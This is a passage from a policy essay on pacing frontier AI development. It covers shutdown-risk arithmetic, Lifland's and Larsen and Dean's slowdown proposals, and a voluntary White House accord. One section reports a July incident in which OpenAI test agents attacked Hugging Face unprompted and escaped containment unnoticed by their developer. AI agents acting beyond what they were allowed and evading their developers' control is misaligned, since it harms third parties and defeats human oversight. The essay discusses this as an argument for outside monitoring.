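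Whether the maxim applies to AI depends on how often haste causes accidents and how long each accident delays progress. Suppose a laboratory can finish a new model every four months, with a 10 per cent chance each time of an accident that leads the government to shut down development for two years. Counting shutdowns, each model takes 6.4 months on average. If a fifth month of testing lowers the chance to 2 per cent, the average falls to about 5.5 months, so the extra testing speeds up development overall.

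If the shutdown would last only six months, the hasty laboratory wins, at 4.6 months against 5.1. The longer delay is believable because the Three Mile Island accident led to years of stricter rules for American reactors. But OpenAI's pause in training GPT-6 Astra lasted only a little over two weeks, according to The Indian Express, although the company held back its largest planned training run for longer. An accelerationist who thinks the public forgives accidents quickly has no such reason to slow down. The calculation leaves out the risk of extinction.

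### Whether Amodei asks for enough

The AI Futures Project complained that Amodei asked for too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports the risk assessments, the testing and the evaluators, and likes the waiting period. But he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without falling behind.

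Amodei calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable. The group's estimates show how far apart they are:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Start one model's training six weeks late | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day waiting period for every new model | About 2 weeks before AI research is fully automatic |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months before the same point |
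| Limit capabilities research to 15% of computing | About a year before an intelligence explosion |

Lifland's figures come from the group's own forecasting model and are very uncertain, and he thinks the first is slightly too low. That figure is so small because researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait to start a training run. The waiting periods have a larger effect because they keep researchers from using the best new model in their work.

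The last row comes from the group's own proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). Companies would disclose how they divide their computing power, and an independent auditor would check the disclosures. The companies would then shift most of the computing power used for capabilities research (making AI more capable) to safety research and serving customers. In the paper's example, capabilities research falls from 64 per cent of computing power to 19 per cent.

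This version could appeal to techno-optimists because the public would get more use out of existing models. Officials also wouldn't have to judge whether a model is safe, since an auditor would only have to measure computing. Its weakness is that a company has a strong incentive to classify its research as something else, and much of the work that makes a model reliable also makes it more capable. Larsen and Dean doubt that the year would be enough and want governments to use it to set up a longer-lasting system.

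Pacing has no agreed definition, so when Altman, Musk and Hassabis all said within days that they agreed with Amodei, they were not necessarily agreeing to the same thing. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) defines it as choosing a speed and changing it as security improves or worsens, unlike a pause, which stops progress and may restart it in worse conditions. He notes that endorsing pacing in general is much easier than defending any particular way of doing it.

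### The White House accord and the case for self-management

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although NDTV Profit reports that Trump called it morally binding.

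The accord asks for much less than Amodei did, which helps explain why a president who had just rejected a slowdown could sign it. It doesn't limit the pace of AI development or give any official the power to block a model, so people who oppose approval agencies can accept it. Nvidia signed only weeks after Huang accused AI laboratories of stirring up hysteria to create demand. Amodei welcomed the accord for advocating steps similar to his embedded evaluators, but two months later he asked Congress to make such steps mandatory. He argued that self-regulation was not a complete solution because one careless company can endanger everyone.

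The July attack bears directly on two earlier claims. Anjney Midha of a16z said in 2024 that models going rogue was largely science fiction, and Andreessen argued in 2023 that AI cannot want anything. The agents may not have wanted anything, but they attacked Hugging Face without being told to. OpenAI, which has some of the best engineers in the field, built the test and failed to contain it. Its technical report says the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

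People who trust developers could fairly argue that this is how engineering improves. The damage was small, and OpenAI paused some of its training and published what went wrong, so its rivals could learn from it. The founders of e/acc have always considered such work ordinary reliability engineering. Jason Crawford's history of factory safety only partly supports this view, because companies improved safety mainly once injuries cost them money, and Hugging Face's losses were too small to give OpenAI the same incentive.

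The attack also doesn't prove Amodei's larger fear, that a swarm could threaten the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. That is a forecast, and defenders will have better AI by then too. But the attack does undermine the claim that developers will know when their own systems have escaped. That is a reason to want someone other than the developers to monitor those systems, even for people who reject limits on the pace of AI development.

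Outside evaluators will help only if they have enough access to find problems and can report them without risking their income. Mowshowitz says Anthropic and OpenAI have given evaluators some access, but not the full access employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. With that much money at stake, Accenture has the same reason to be lenient as the Indian auditors had when the factories they audited chose and paid them.
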